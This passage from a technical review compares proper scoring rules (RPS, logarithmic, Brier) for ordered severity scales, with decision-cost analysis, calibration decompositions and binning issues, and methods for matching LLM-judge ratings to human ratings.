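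This is odd, but it gives the forecaster no reason to misreport. If levels 2 and 4 really have a 45% chance each, the two-peaked report has the best expected RPS. Whether the RPS ranks the two forecasts wrongly for this incident depends on what they were for. An engineer who gets up only for level 5 would have stayed asleep with the two-peaked forecast and got up unnecessarily with the other. A dispatcher who sends level-3 incidents to a particular team would have preferred the forecast that gave level 3 a probability of 0.40.

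Du also disputes the usual claim that the RPS gives credit for probability near the outcome. The RPS satisfies Staël von Holstein's definition of distance, which compares cumulative probabilities, but Du points out that Staël von Holstein called this definition rather restrictive. Under another definition from the same period, the RPS is not sensitive to distance.

A score could also depend only on the probabilities of the true level and its immediate neighbours. Dawid and colleagues study proper scores of this kind, which do not necessarily give credit for near misses. One such score adds $-\ln\big(p_y/(p_y + p_j)\big)$ for each neighbour $j$ of the true level $y$, and is strictly proper among forecasts that give every level some probability. For the severity incident from the first section, Near scores 0.77 and Far scores a perfect 0, because Far put no probability on the neighbouring levels,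 3 and 5.

In Du's view, the logarithmic score has another advantage because its differences can be interpreted without knowing the true distribution. With logarithms to base 2, a lead of one bit means that a forecaster gave the outcomes, on average, twice the probability that a rival did. The lead also stays the same if the forecaster changes the units, whereas a lead under the continuous RPS may not. Du converts two forecasts of wind speed into forecasts of wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed. For any speed between 11.5 and about 11.9, the better-scoring forecast under the continuous RPS changes with the conversion.

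Units also matter when evaluators average over cases. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that the continuous RPS gives more weight to cases with large uncertainty, which can produce unintuitive rankings. If a forecaster misjudges the spread by the same proportion in two cases, and the quantity is ten times more uncertain in one of them, that case counts ten times as much. The effect is limited on a five-level scale because an honest forecast's expected RPS is never above 1.

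### How quickly each score finds the better forecaster

Wheatcroft also tested the scores by simulation. In his first experiment, he took a pair of forecasts, α and β, from one of the five matches and drew each of $n$ results from one of them, chosen with equal probability. One forecaster always reported the distribution that the result was drawn from, and a second always reported the other one. Wheatcroft measured how often each score gave the first forecaster the better average.

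He plotted the rates as curves. The approximate rates below follow from his set-up, with a tie counting as half:

| Match | Results | Logarithmic | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 25 | 79% | 79% | 74% |
| 4 | 100 | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 25 | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 100 | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The logarithmic score always does at least as well as the other rules, but its lead is small except in match 4, where the RPS needs about 60% more results to reach the same reliability. Both forecasts in match 4 give the home win a probability of 0.6, so a home win is no evidence about which forecaster is exact. After a home win, the logarithmic and Brier scores leave the comparison unchanged, but the RPS gives whoever reported α an advantage of 0.04. Since α is the true distribution only half the time, this advantage adds noise in the 60% of matches that end in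 a home win.

In the second experiment, Wheatcroft drew true distributions from the betting odds on 39,343 real matches and paired each with a slightly different forecast from the same collection. When the two forecasts differed by less than 0.01 or 0.025 per result on average, the logarithmic score most often gave the exact forecaster the better score, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. With looser limits of 0.05 and 0.1, the logarithmic score generally kept a significant lead, and the other two were about equal.

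The design of these experiments favours the logarithmic score. When one of two forecasters is exactly right, comparing the total logarithms of their probabilities is the same as comparing likelihoods, which is the most powerful test by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In the first experiment, where the two forecasters are interchangeable, no score could do better on average. *TypedBench* and other AI benchmarks never include an exact forecaster. Wheatcroft acknowledges that all real forecasters are imperfect and leaves to future work the question of which imperfect ones to prefer.

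For imperfect forecasters, more data may not help. Suppose the five severity levels really occur with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), and two models always return the same forecast. Muddled overrates level 1 at the expense of level 2. Complacent gives critical incidents 1% instead of 10% and moves the difference to level 1. The table shows how much each model's expected penalty exceeds that of an exact forecaster:

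| Model | Forecast | Logarithmic | Brier | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | (0.25, 0.05, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.186 | 0.045 | 0.023 |
| Complacent | (0.19, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.01) | 0.166 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

With enough cases, the RPS will almost always rank Muddled first, and the other two scores will almost always rank Complacent first. Whether confusing the two mildest levels is worse than missing nine in ten critical incidents depends on what the scale is for, so collecting more incidents cannot settle it.

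### Removing the worst forecasts

Galdran's experiments point the other way. He trained a neural network on two grading tasks: 17,270 heart images from 577 patients, with three stages of aortic stenosis, and retinal photographs with five stages of diabetic eye disease, of which 53,576 were for testing. He sorted the network's test forecasts by each score and removed the worst ones step by step. At each step he measured the most probable grades of the remaining cases by quadratic weighted kappa and by expected cost, which charges more for larger misses. A score that finds the serious errors should make both measures improve quickly. Galdran summarized each curve by the area under it:

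| Forecasts sorted by | Heart, kappa (higher is better) | Heart, cost (lower is better) | Eye, kappa | Eye, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 13.46 | 3.76 | 17.36 | 2.84 |
| Logarithmic | 13.56 | 3.62 | 17.44 | 2.67 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 2.68 | 17.81 | 1.99 |
| Squared absolute RPS | 14.95 | 2.53 | 17.86 | 1.88 |

On both tasks, the RPS lowers the cost figure by about a quarter compared with the logarithmic score, and the gaps are large relative to the variation across 50 resamplings. This is useful evidence for someone who wants to review a model's worst mistakes on an ordered scale.

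Galdran's test is weaker evidence that the RPS is the better score in general. Both of its measures penalize far misses more heavily than near ones, which gives an advantage to a score that ranks far misses first for removal. Accuracy, which treats all misses alike, would not have given that advantage. The squared absolute RPS came first in every column even though it is improper and can reward a forecaster for false certainty, so an evaluator cannot use the test to decide which score is safe as an incentive.

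Each side has therefore tested the scores against its own idea of a good forecast. Wheatcroft valued being exactly right, while Galdran valued avoiding large errors. A more neutral approach is to ask how much errors harm the people who use the forecasts.

### Scores as averages of decision costs

Suppose an engineer must decide whether to get up for an incident. A miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $A$. If the incident is serious with probability $P$, staying in bed has an expected cost of $PM$, and getting up has an expected cost of $(1-P)A$. The engineer should get up when $P$ exceeds the threshold

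$$c = \frac{A}{M + A}.$$

The threshold is 1/2 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/11, or about 9%, if a miss is ten times as bad.

In 1989 Mark Schervish showed that proper scores for two outcomes are weighted averages of such losses over all thresholds. The beta family from the section on the Brier and logarithmic scores is one example.

The RPS applies the Brier score at every boundary, so it has a decision version too. Imagine a user who acts when the forecast probability of a level above $k$ exceeds $c$. Let $\ell_k(c)$ be $1-c$ if the user misses, $c$ for a false alarm, and 0 otherwise. Then

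$$\mathrm{RPS} = 2 \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \int_0^1 \ell_k(c)\, dc .$$

Every boundary has the same weight, and so does every threshold. A third of the threshold weight therefore goes to users for whom neither a miss nor a false alarm is more than twice as bad as the other. Users for whom a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm get only 1/11.

This representation explains when a far miss deserves a larger penalty. If people make a separate decision at each boundary, a forecast that is wrong by four levels can mislead all of them, and their losses add up. If a wrong level simply sends a case to the wrong team, which sends it back, a far miss does no more harm than a near one, and the Brier score fits better. The logarithmic score also corresponds to a particular user, a bettor. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) shows that it is equivalent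 to the expected returns from bets placed in proportion to the forecast probabilities. A bettor who staked money on a draw loses it whether the home or the away team wins.

### When a missed critical case costs ten times a false alarm

Take the five-level severity scale and suppose that each error at the three lower boundaries costs 1, in either direction. At the top boundary, a false alarm costs 1 and missing a critical incident costs 10. Since $M = (M + A)(1 - c)$ and $A = (M + A)c$, the total cost of a decision at each boundary is $M + A$ times the loss $\ell_k(c)$. The weights follow directly:

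| Boundary | Miss | False alarm | Threshold | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Between 4 and 5 | 10 | 1 | 1/11 | 11 |

The top boundary gets 5.5 times the weight of each of the others, or 65% of the total. Using the weights 2, 2, 2 and 11 in a weighted RPS would capture this difference but not the change of threshold. Multiplying a boundary's squared error by 5.5 makes both misses and false alarms there 5.5 times as important, so it doesn't make misses worse than false alarms.

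Suppose 15% of incidents of a certain kind are critical. One model always gives a 6% probability that such an incident is critical, another always gives 25%, and their forecasts are otherwise the same. The engineer gets up when the probability is above 9%. With the first model, the engineer never gets up, and the average cost is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 per incident. With the second, the engineer always gets up, and the average cost is 0.85. The RPS still ranks the first model higher, whatever positive weights the boundaries are given, because 6% is closer to 15% than 25% is (a squared error of 0.0081 against 0.0100).

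On the same yes-or-no question, the logarithmic score ranks the model at 25% first because it gives low thresholds more weight. That model's expected loss is 0.030 above the best possible, against 0.052 for the model at 6%. Locality plays no part because there are only two outcomes. The ranked logarithmic score would also put the model at 25% first on the full scale. This ranking agrees with the engineer's costs, but the logarithmic score won't always do so. If the second model's probability were 30% instead of 25%, the engineer would make the same decisions, but the logarithmic score would rank the model at 6% first.

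An evaluator with one fixed decision can score forecasts by the loss that results from the decision. This is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 10% and 90% lead to the same action. To keep an incentive for exact probabilities, the evaluator can spread the weight around the threshold. Beta(2,11), which peaks at 1/11, ranks the model at 25% first. MacKay suggests a different asymmetric score for rare events such as earthquakes. Written as a penalty, it is $q$ when nothing happens and $q - \ln q$ when the event occurs, up to a constant, and it gives a threshold $c$ a weight of $1/c$. A forecaster who raises the probability from one in a million to one in ten gives up about a tenth of the reward for a period without an earthquake, but loses far less if one occurs.

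An evaluator who cares most about critical cases does not have to use the RPS, either. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* gives a general method for focusing a score on part of the scale without creating an incentive to misreport there. The method treats all outcomes outside the region of interest as one. On the severity scale, an evaluator could merge levels 1 to 3, keep 4 and 5 separate, and use the logarithmic score on the resulting three groups.

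### Acting on probabilities that are wrong

Penalties for wrong decisions also show whether a model's probabilities are good enough to act on. *TypedBench* tested this with 500 synthetic support tickets whose priority, from 0 to 4, follows from a stated rule. The penalty was 2 for each level a ticket's priority was set too low and 1 for each level too high. The models were Jev, three sizes of the open model family Kev, and two versions of the open model Laya.

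*TypedBench* compared two ways of using each model. One takes the most probable level, and the other takes the level with the lowest expected cost according to the model's probabilities. At these costs the threshold is 1/3, so the second method raises the priority above a level whenever the model gives the higher levels a total probability of more than 1/3. The costs are per 10,000 decisions, and the RPS appears to be divided by 4, the number of boundaries:

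| Model | RPS | Cost of the top answer | Cost of acting on the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.024 | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev 9B | 0.080 | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev 4B | 0.087 | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.129 | 11,924 | 10,802 |
| Kev 0.8B | 0.136 | 13,580 | 9,860 |
| Laya, English version | 0.169 | 12,740 | 11,840 |

For Jev and Kev 9B, the two most accurate models, acting on the probabilities cost more than taking the top answer. The cost more than doubled for Jev and rose by two thirds for Kev 9B. Acting on the probabilities saved money with the weaker models, though the saving for the two versions of Laya could be due to chance. The increases for Jev and Kev 9B were still clear after *TypedBench* accounted for the tickets coming from only 15 templates.

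With accurate probabilities this could not happen on average, because the second method always picks the level with the lowest expected cost. But Jev and Kev 9B are underconfident. Suppose a model gives level 2 a probability of 0.60, level 3 0.36 and level 4 0.04. The expected cost is then 0.68 for choosing level 3 and 0.88 for choosing level 2, so the cost rule picks level 3. If 90% of such tickets are really at level 2, 9% at level 3 and 1% at level 4, the true expected costs are 0.92 for level 3 and 0.22 for level 2. Most of the tickets whose priority the cost rule changed had the right priority before.

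The RPS did not predict these costs reliably. Kev 9B has a slightly better RPS than Kev 4B, yet acting on its probabilities cost 7,960, compared with 5,000 for Kev 4B. The RPS averages over all thresholds, whereas these costs depend on the forecasts near one of them. A team that knows what its errors cost should directly measure the cost of acting on the probabilities, and should compare it with the cost of taking the top answer.

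The penalty for underconfidence grows as the costs become more unequal. For both Jev and Kev 9B, acting on the probabilities cost more than taking the top answer once the cost ratio reached about 1.5 to 1. At 20 to 1, it cost 6.5 times as much for Jev and 2.6 times as much for Kev 9B. *TypedBench* used the same 20-to-1 ratio for phishing emails, which puts the threshold for flagging a message at 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev gave almost all legitimate emails a phishing probability above that threshold, so the cost rule flagged 498 of 500 emails. Its cost was 4,820 per 10,000 decisions, compared with 4,860 for flagging every email without a model.

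## Calibration and the decomposition of a score

Jev had the best ranked probability score (RPS) in the support-ticket test, yet acting on its probabilities cost more than taking its top answer. An average score can hide this fault because it combines how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies with how well the model separates serious cases from mild ones. Meteorologists call the first quality reliability, or calibration, and the second resolution. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to extract both from a Brier score.

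### Murphy's three terms

Suppose a model estimates the probability that an incident's severity is at least 4. It gives 0.8 to 50 incidents, of which 30 turn out to be that severe, and 0.2 to another 50, of which 10 do. Counting only the "yes" term, as is usual for such questions, its Brier score is

$$\frac{30(0.2)^2 + 20(0.8)^2 + 10(0.8)^2 + 40(0.2)^2}{100} = 0.22 .$$

To split this number, sort the $N$ cases into groups that received the same forecast. Group $g$ has $n_g$ cases, a forecast $P_g$ and an observed frequency $f_g$, and the base rate over all cases is $\bar o$. The average squared error inside a group is the squared gap between forecast and frequency plus the variance of the outcomes:

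$$(P_g - f_g)^2 + f_g(1 - f_g) .$$

The variance of all the outcomes together, $\bar o(1-\bar o)$, equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them. Solving for the part inside the groups and substituting gives Murphy's formula:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(P_g - f_g)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}(f_g - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

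For the 100 incidents this is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. The reliability penalty of 0.02 comes entirely from the incidents at 0.8, since only 60% of them were severe. Resolution lowers the score by 0.04 because severe incidents were three times as common in one group as in the other. The uncertainty term of 0.24 depends only on the test set.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the same terms by comparing three scores. The original forecasts score 0.22. Replacing each forecast with its group's frequency, 0.6 or 0.2, gives 0.20, and forecasting the base rate every time gives 0.24. Reliability is 0.22 − 0.20, resolution is 0.24 − 0.20, and uncertainty is 0.24.

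A model that always answers 0.4 is perfectly calibrated here, but its resolution is zero, so it scores 0.24, worse than the overconfident model. The expected calibration error (ECE) reverses this ranking, with 0 for the constant model and 0.10 for the overconfident one, because it ignores resolution. It measures the same gaps as the reliability term but doesn't square them.

Resolution can also make a model look better than it is. A benchmark might contain equal numbers of incidents from two companies, with 70% of one company's incidents severe and 10% of the other's. A model that reads only the company's name and returns its base rate would have a resolution of 0.09, more than twice that of the model above. Siegert recommends measuring resolution against the best forecast available without the model. Here that forecast is each company's base rate, so the model's resolution would be zero.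 For forecasts of European summer temperatures, he found that resolution under the continuous RPS fell from 0.079 to 0.043 degrees when he measured it against a forecast based on the previous summer instead of the long-run distribution.

### What recalibration can repair

An evaluator who knows that forecasts of 0.8 come true 60% of the time can replace 0.8 with 0.6. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that this correction gives the best expected score of any forecast computed from the original one. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, but it cannot improve resolution.

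A model's resolution is limited by the information it discards. Suppose the 50 incidents at 0.8 are of two kinds, 25 with a 90% chance of being severe and 25 with a 30% chance, and a careful reader could tell them apart. The frequency in the group is still 60%. Recalibration lowers the Brier score by 0.02, and separating the two kinds would lower it by a further 0.045. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call this second loss the grouping term and show that it exists for every proper score. A calibration curve does not reveal it. In their example, half the cases have a 90% chance and half a 10% chance, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.16 worse than if each case were forecast at its actual chance.

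The remedy therefore depends on which term is large. A model with poor reliability needs a correction fitted on separate, labelled cases, but no adjustment of the output will help a model with a large grouping loss, which needs to use more of its input. Bröcker adds that a better-informed forecaster can score worse than a less-informed one if its probabilities are unreliable, so ranking models by raw score may put the more useful one second.

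Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that averaging calibrated scores does not guarantee a calibrated result. Suppose half of all incidents are severe and each of two judges relies on a separate clue that is right 80% of the time, whatever the other clue shows. Each judge reports 0.8 or 0.2 and is calibrated. When both report 0.8, their average is also 0.8, but the true probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. A panel's average score may therefore need recalibration even when each judge is calibrated.

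### One boundary at a time

Since the RPS adds up one-term Brier scores, Murphy's formula applies to each boundary separately. Suppose the model returned these two distributions for the same 100 incidents:

| Incidents | Forecast for levels 1 to 5 | Number observed at levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) | 0, 5, 15, 20, 10 |
| 50 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 20, 10, 10, 5, 5 |

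The split is then:

| Question | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2? | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.1200 |
| At least 3? | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2275 | 0.1650 |
| At least 4? | 0.02 | 0.0400 | 0.2400 | 0.2200 |
| Level 5? | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 | 0.1450 |
| RPS | 0.04 | 0.1450 | 0.7550 | 0.6500 |

The model's total RPS is better than the 0.755 that the base rates would score, but its score for level 5, critical incidents, is worse than the base rate's (0.145 against 0.1275). The model hardly distinguishes critical incidents from the rest, and it overstates their probability in half the cases. Someone who uses the scale mainly to catch critical incidents would miss this if they looked only at the total RPS.

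Bröcker extends the split to any strictly proper score on a finite set of outcomes. Uncertainty becomes the expected score of the base rates. Resolution and reliability become average distances, measured from the observed frequencies to the base rates and to the forecasts, and each score supplies its own distance. For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the question "at least 4?", the logarithmic split is

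$$0.052 - 0.086 + 0.673 = 0.639 .$$

Miscalibration cancels 61% of the benefit of resolution here, compared with half under the Brier score. How much of a model's poor performance an evaluator attributes to miscalibration therefore depends on which score they use.

Bröcker groups cases by the whole forecast distribution, whereas the table groups them by the forecast at each boundary. With only two distributions, the results are the same. In general the results differ, because two distributions can give the same forecast at one boundary and different forecasts at others.

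### Too many bins, too few bins

Models seldom give exactly the same probability twice, so evaluators sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and treat each bin as a group. The number of bins affects the reliability and resolution terms. If every forecast had its own bin, the observed frequency in each bin would be 0 or 1, the reliability term would equal the Brier score, and resolution would equal uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would then look badly calibrated if it gave probabilities between 0 and 1, such as 0.7.

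Ordinary numbers of bins cause a milder form of the same error. As with ECE, chance variation within the bins gives even a perfectly calibrated forecaster a positive reliability term. When the forecasts in each bin are equal, the term's expected value is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_g P_g(1 - P_g) .$$

Chance variation also inflates resolution. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* lists this bias and the need for binning among the limitations of Murphy's method.

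The bias matters in a recent comparison of AI agents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, organised copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five ways and had each arrangement forecast the same 100 prediction markets. They sorted the forecasts into ten bins:

| Arrangement | Brier | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
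| Sequential pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 |
| Debate with peer critique | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Agents that must reach consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 |

The table is weak evidence that the orchestrator separated the markets best and finished third because of its calibration. With 100 cases and ten occupied bins centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on, the formula gives a calibration error of about 0.017 even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The pipeline's 0.013 is below that, and the worst value in the table is only 0.009 above it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn that about ten markets per bin are too few for stable estimates. They count their prediction that the orchestrator would have low calibration error as failed, but the data hardly show whether it was right or wrong. Siegert's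 (2013) *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* derives approximate sampling variances for the three terms, which an evaluator can use to check such differences.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose half the forecasts are 0.61 and half are 0.79, and the events happen 71% and 69% of the time, respectively. In a single bin from 0.6 to 0.8, the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.70, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.7 raises ECE to 0.10. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme) cites several studies in which binned measures severely underestimated calibration error.

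Binning can also stop the three terms from adding up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal. The true Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins, the three terms added up to as much as 25% more. This happens because the formula with bins in effect replaces each forecast with its bin's average. Stephenson and colleagues restore the total with two extra terms, one for the variance of the forecasts inside each bin and one for their covariance with the outcomes. Siegert's score differences use the original forecasts and always add up exactly.

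Decomposing a score requires choosing how to recalibrate the forecasts, and that choice can change the reliability term. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether a summer would be warmer than the last, Siegert found a reliability term of 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a smooth logistic curve.

### Letting the data choose the bins

In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) remove the choice of bins for yes-or-no questions. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve in which a higher forecast never corresponds to a lower frequency. They motivate the method with 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, for which diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins look drastically different.

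The algorithm, called pool-adjacent-violators, is short. Sort the cases by forecast and start with each distinct forecast in its own bin. Wherever a bin has a lower frequency than the bin before it, merge the two and recompute the frequency. Repeat until no frequency falls. For six forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the event at 0.2 comes too early, so the algorithm merges the middle cases:

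| Forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The evaluator then computes Siegert's score differences, using the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the resulting terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Miscalibration and discrimination are never negative under any proper score, and miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty always equals the mean score. If the model uses only a few distinct forecast values and the observed frequencies rise with them, the terms of the Brier score are exactly Murphy's, as they are for the 100 incidents.

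These are the Brier results for Niamey. The last column, uncertainty minus discrimination, is the score after recalibration:

| Forecast | Brier | Miscalibration | Discrimination | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| Ensemble with statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
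| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.188 |

The European ensemble scored worse than the 0.244 that always forecasting the base rate would get. But it distinguished wet days from dry ones better than two competing forecasts did, and recalibration would move it from last place to second.

That projection is optimistic, because the method fits its curve to the same 86 days on which it measures the improvement. This bias can be large. In the six-case example, miscalibration makes up 0.082 of the Brier score of 0.193, and most of that 0.082 could be luck. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve would stray by chance. To estimate what recalibration will achieve on new cases, the evaluator should fit the curve on one set of labels and score it on another.

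On an ordered scale, an evaluator can apply the method at each boundary. The corrected curves may then be inconsistent, for example by giving "at least 4" a higher probability than "at least 3" for some incident. This is harmless if the curves are used only for diagnosis, but an application that needs a full distribution has to reconcile them.

### Calibrated about what?

Calibration has one meaning for a yes-or-no question but several for a five-level scale. Papers that report ECE without specifying a definition usually use the weakest one, confidence calibration, which concerns only the most probable level. Among answers given with 60% confidence, 60% should be right.

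Suppose a model always gives level 3 a probability of 0.6 and level 4 a probability of 0.4. Level 3 is true in 60% of cases, so its top-level ECE is zero. In the other 40%, the true level might be 1 or it might be 5:

| Event | Forecast | Frequency if the rest are level 1 | Frequency if the rest are level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Exactly 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Exactly 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
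| Exactly 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| At least 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| At least 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| At least 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

Top-level ECE is zero whether the rest are level 1 or level 5. If they are level 1, the model's probability of "at least 4" is 0.4 too high, and an engineer who gets up whenever that probability exceeds 10% would get up needlessly for every one of these incidents. If they are level 5, the probability of "at least 4" is exactly right and the engineer's decision is sound, although the model never warns of a critical incident.

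Class-wise calibration checks the probability of every level. It detects the fault in both cases, but the average gap over the five levels is 0.16 either way because the measure ignores how far apart the levels are. Checking the four boundaries instead gives an average gap of 0.30 if the rest are level 1 and 0.10 if they are level 5. The RPS rewards calibration at the boundaries, which also benefits decisions of the form "act if the level is at least $k$".

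A model can be calibrated at every level of a graded scale and still be miscalibrated at a boundary between levels. For example, a model might give half the incidents on a four-level scale the distribution (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) when the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the other half (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3) when the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3). Levels 1 and 3 are calibrated because each always gets a probability of 0.3 and occurs in 30% of all incidents. Levels 2 and 4 are calibrated because their probabilities match the frequencies in each half. But the model gives "level 1 or 2" a probability of 0.6 in the first half, where the frequency is 0.7, and 0.4 in the second, where the frequency is 0.3.

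Calibration of the full distribution rules out all these faults. It requires that, among incidents given the same predicted distribution, each level occurs in exactly the predicted proportion. Few test sets are large enough to check this directly. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, five levels allow 1,001 distributions, whereas checking the four boundaries between levels in ten bins each requires 40 frequencies. An evaluator who knows which boundaries trigger an action can check those first.

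### Matching a judge's ratings to human ratings

Many LLM judges return only a rating, with no probabilities to check. Researchers still speak of calibrating such a judge when they translate its ratings into human ones. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, borrow a technique from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare marks on different tests. It matches ranks. If 60% of the judge's ratings are 4 or lower, and 60% of human ratings are 3 or lower, then a 4 from the judge becomes a 3. With $F_J$ and $F_H$ for the cumulative distributions of the judge's and the humans' ratings, a rating $j$ becomes

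$$F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big) .$$

The researchers call their version streaming quantile matching because it updates the two distributions after every labelled example. They measure the remaining mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which on a rating scale is the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions at each boundary.

Suppose a lenient judge gives 3, 4 and 5 to 20%, 40% and 40% of answers, while humans give 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The formula changes the judge's 3s to 2s and its 4s to 3s but leaves its 5s unchanged, which reduces the distance from 0.9 to 0.3. The distance cannot reach zero because humans would divide the judge's 5s between 4 and 5, and a rule based only on the score must treat every 5 the same way.

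Subasic and colleagues tested 17 methods on five datasets with five-point scales. Four judges, GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B, supplied 62,621 ratings, and the researchers kept 30% of the data for testing. The table gives the median over all combinations, with the change from the uncorrected judge:

| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
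| Quantile matching | 0.53 (31% better) | 0.26 (28% better) | 55% |
| Quantile matching of full distributions | 0.53 (31% better) | 0.24 (34% better) | 55% |
| Few-shot exemplars | 0.52 (33% better) | 0.31 (15% better) | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 (26% better) | 0.40 (9% worse) | 57% |

Matching full distributions uses the judge's probabilities for all five ratings instead of a single rating. The few-shot exemplar method averages the human ratings of the labelled examples with the most similar judge scores. Quantile matching of single ratings came first in 7 of the 15 combinations of dataset and measure in the paper's detailed results, but the paper's conclusion gives the number as 11.

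The method needs few labels. For methods fitted once on a fixed set of labels, making that set ten times larger reduced error by only 4.3%. Correction helped weaker judges more. Averaged over methods, it closed 84% of the gap in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5. The dataset mattered more than the method. On BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric, no method got within 5% of the reference error, presumably because a score of 4 means different things on different items.

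Isotonic regression lowered the error and made the distribution worse because it predicts the average human rating for each judge rating, and these averages vary less than individual human ratings. If a judge's ratings correlate at 0.5 with human ones, the best linear predictions have only half the spread of the human ratings. Restoring the full spread raises the expected squared error from 0.75 to 1.00 times the variance of the human ratings, which is no better than giving every answer the average human rating. Subasic and colleagues measured absolute error, on which quantile matching did slightly better than isotonic regression, so their results don't show this increase in squared error.

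### The right distribution on the wrong cases

A judge can match the distribution of human ratings perfectly and still rate every answer wrongly. If humans rate half the answers 2 and half 4, and the judge gives 4 to those rated 2 and 2 to those rated 4, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is zero. Quantile matching would change nothing, since the distributions are already identical.

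The measured correlations show the same limit. The median rank correlation between judges and humans was 0.494 both before and after correction. This was inevitable for quantile matching, which never reverses two ratings and so cannot put misordered answers in the right order. The correction fixes the judge's leniency and its use of the scale. That is enough to estimate what share of answers humans would rate 5, as long as new answers resemble the labelled ones, but it adds no information about which answers humans would rate 5.

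The same gap exists for probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use the term global balance for a model whose average forecast equals the base rate, which they note is strictly weaker than calibration. If a model gives "at least 4" a probability of 0.7 for 50 incidents, 5 of which are that severe, and 0.1 for 50 others, 35 of which are, its average forecast and the base rate are both 0.4. Its Brier score is 0.51, more than twice the 0.24 it would get by always forecasting the base rate.

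Checking calibration on individual cases requires more than one human label per case. Jiang and colleagues used data on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item, and compared each model's probabilities directly with the proportions of annotators who chose each label. This method needs no bins, but the labels are expensive to collect, and it treats disagreement between people as the true probability. They also propose a check that needs only two or three annotators, who rate each item on a continuous scale from impossible to certain. The evaluator then compares their rating with an average computed from the model's probabilities. This check ranked five models, including an untrained one, in the same order as the 100 labels did.

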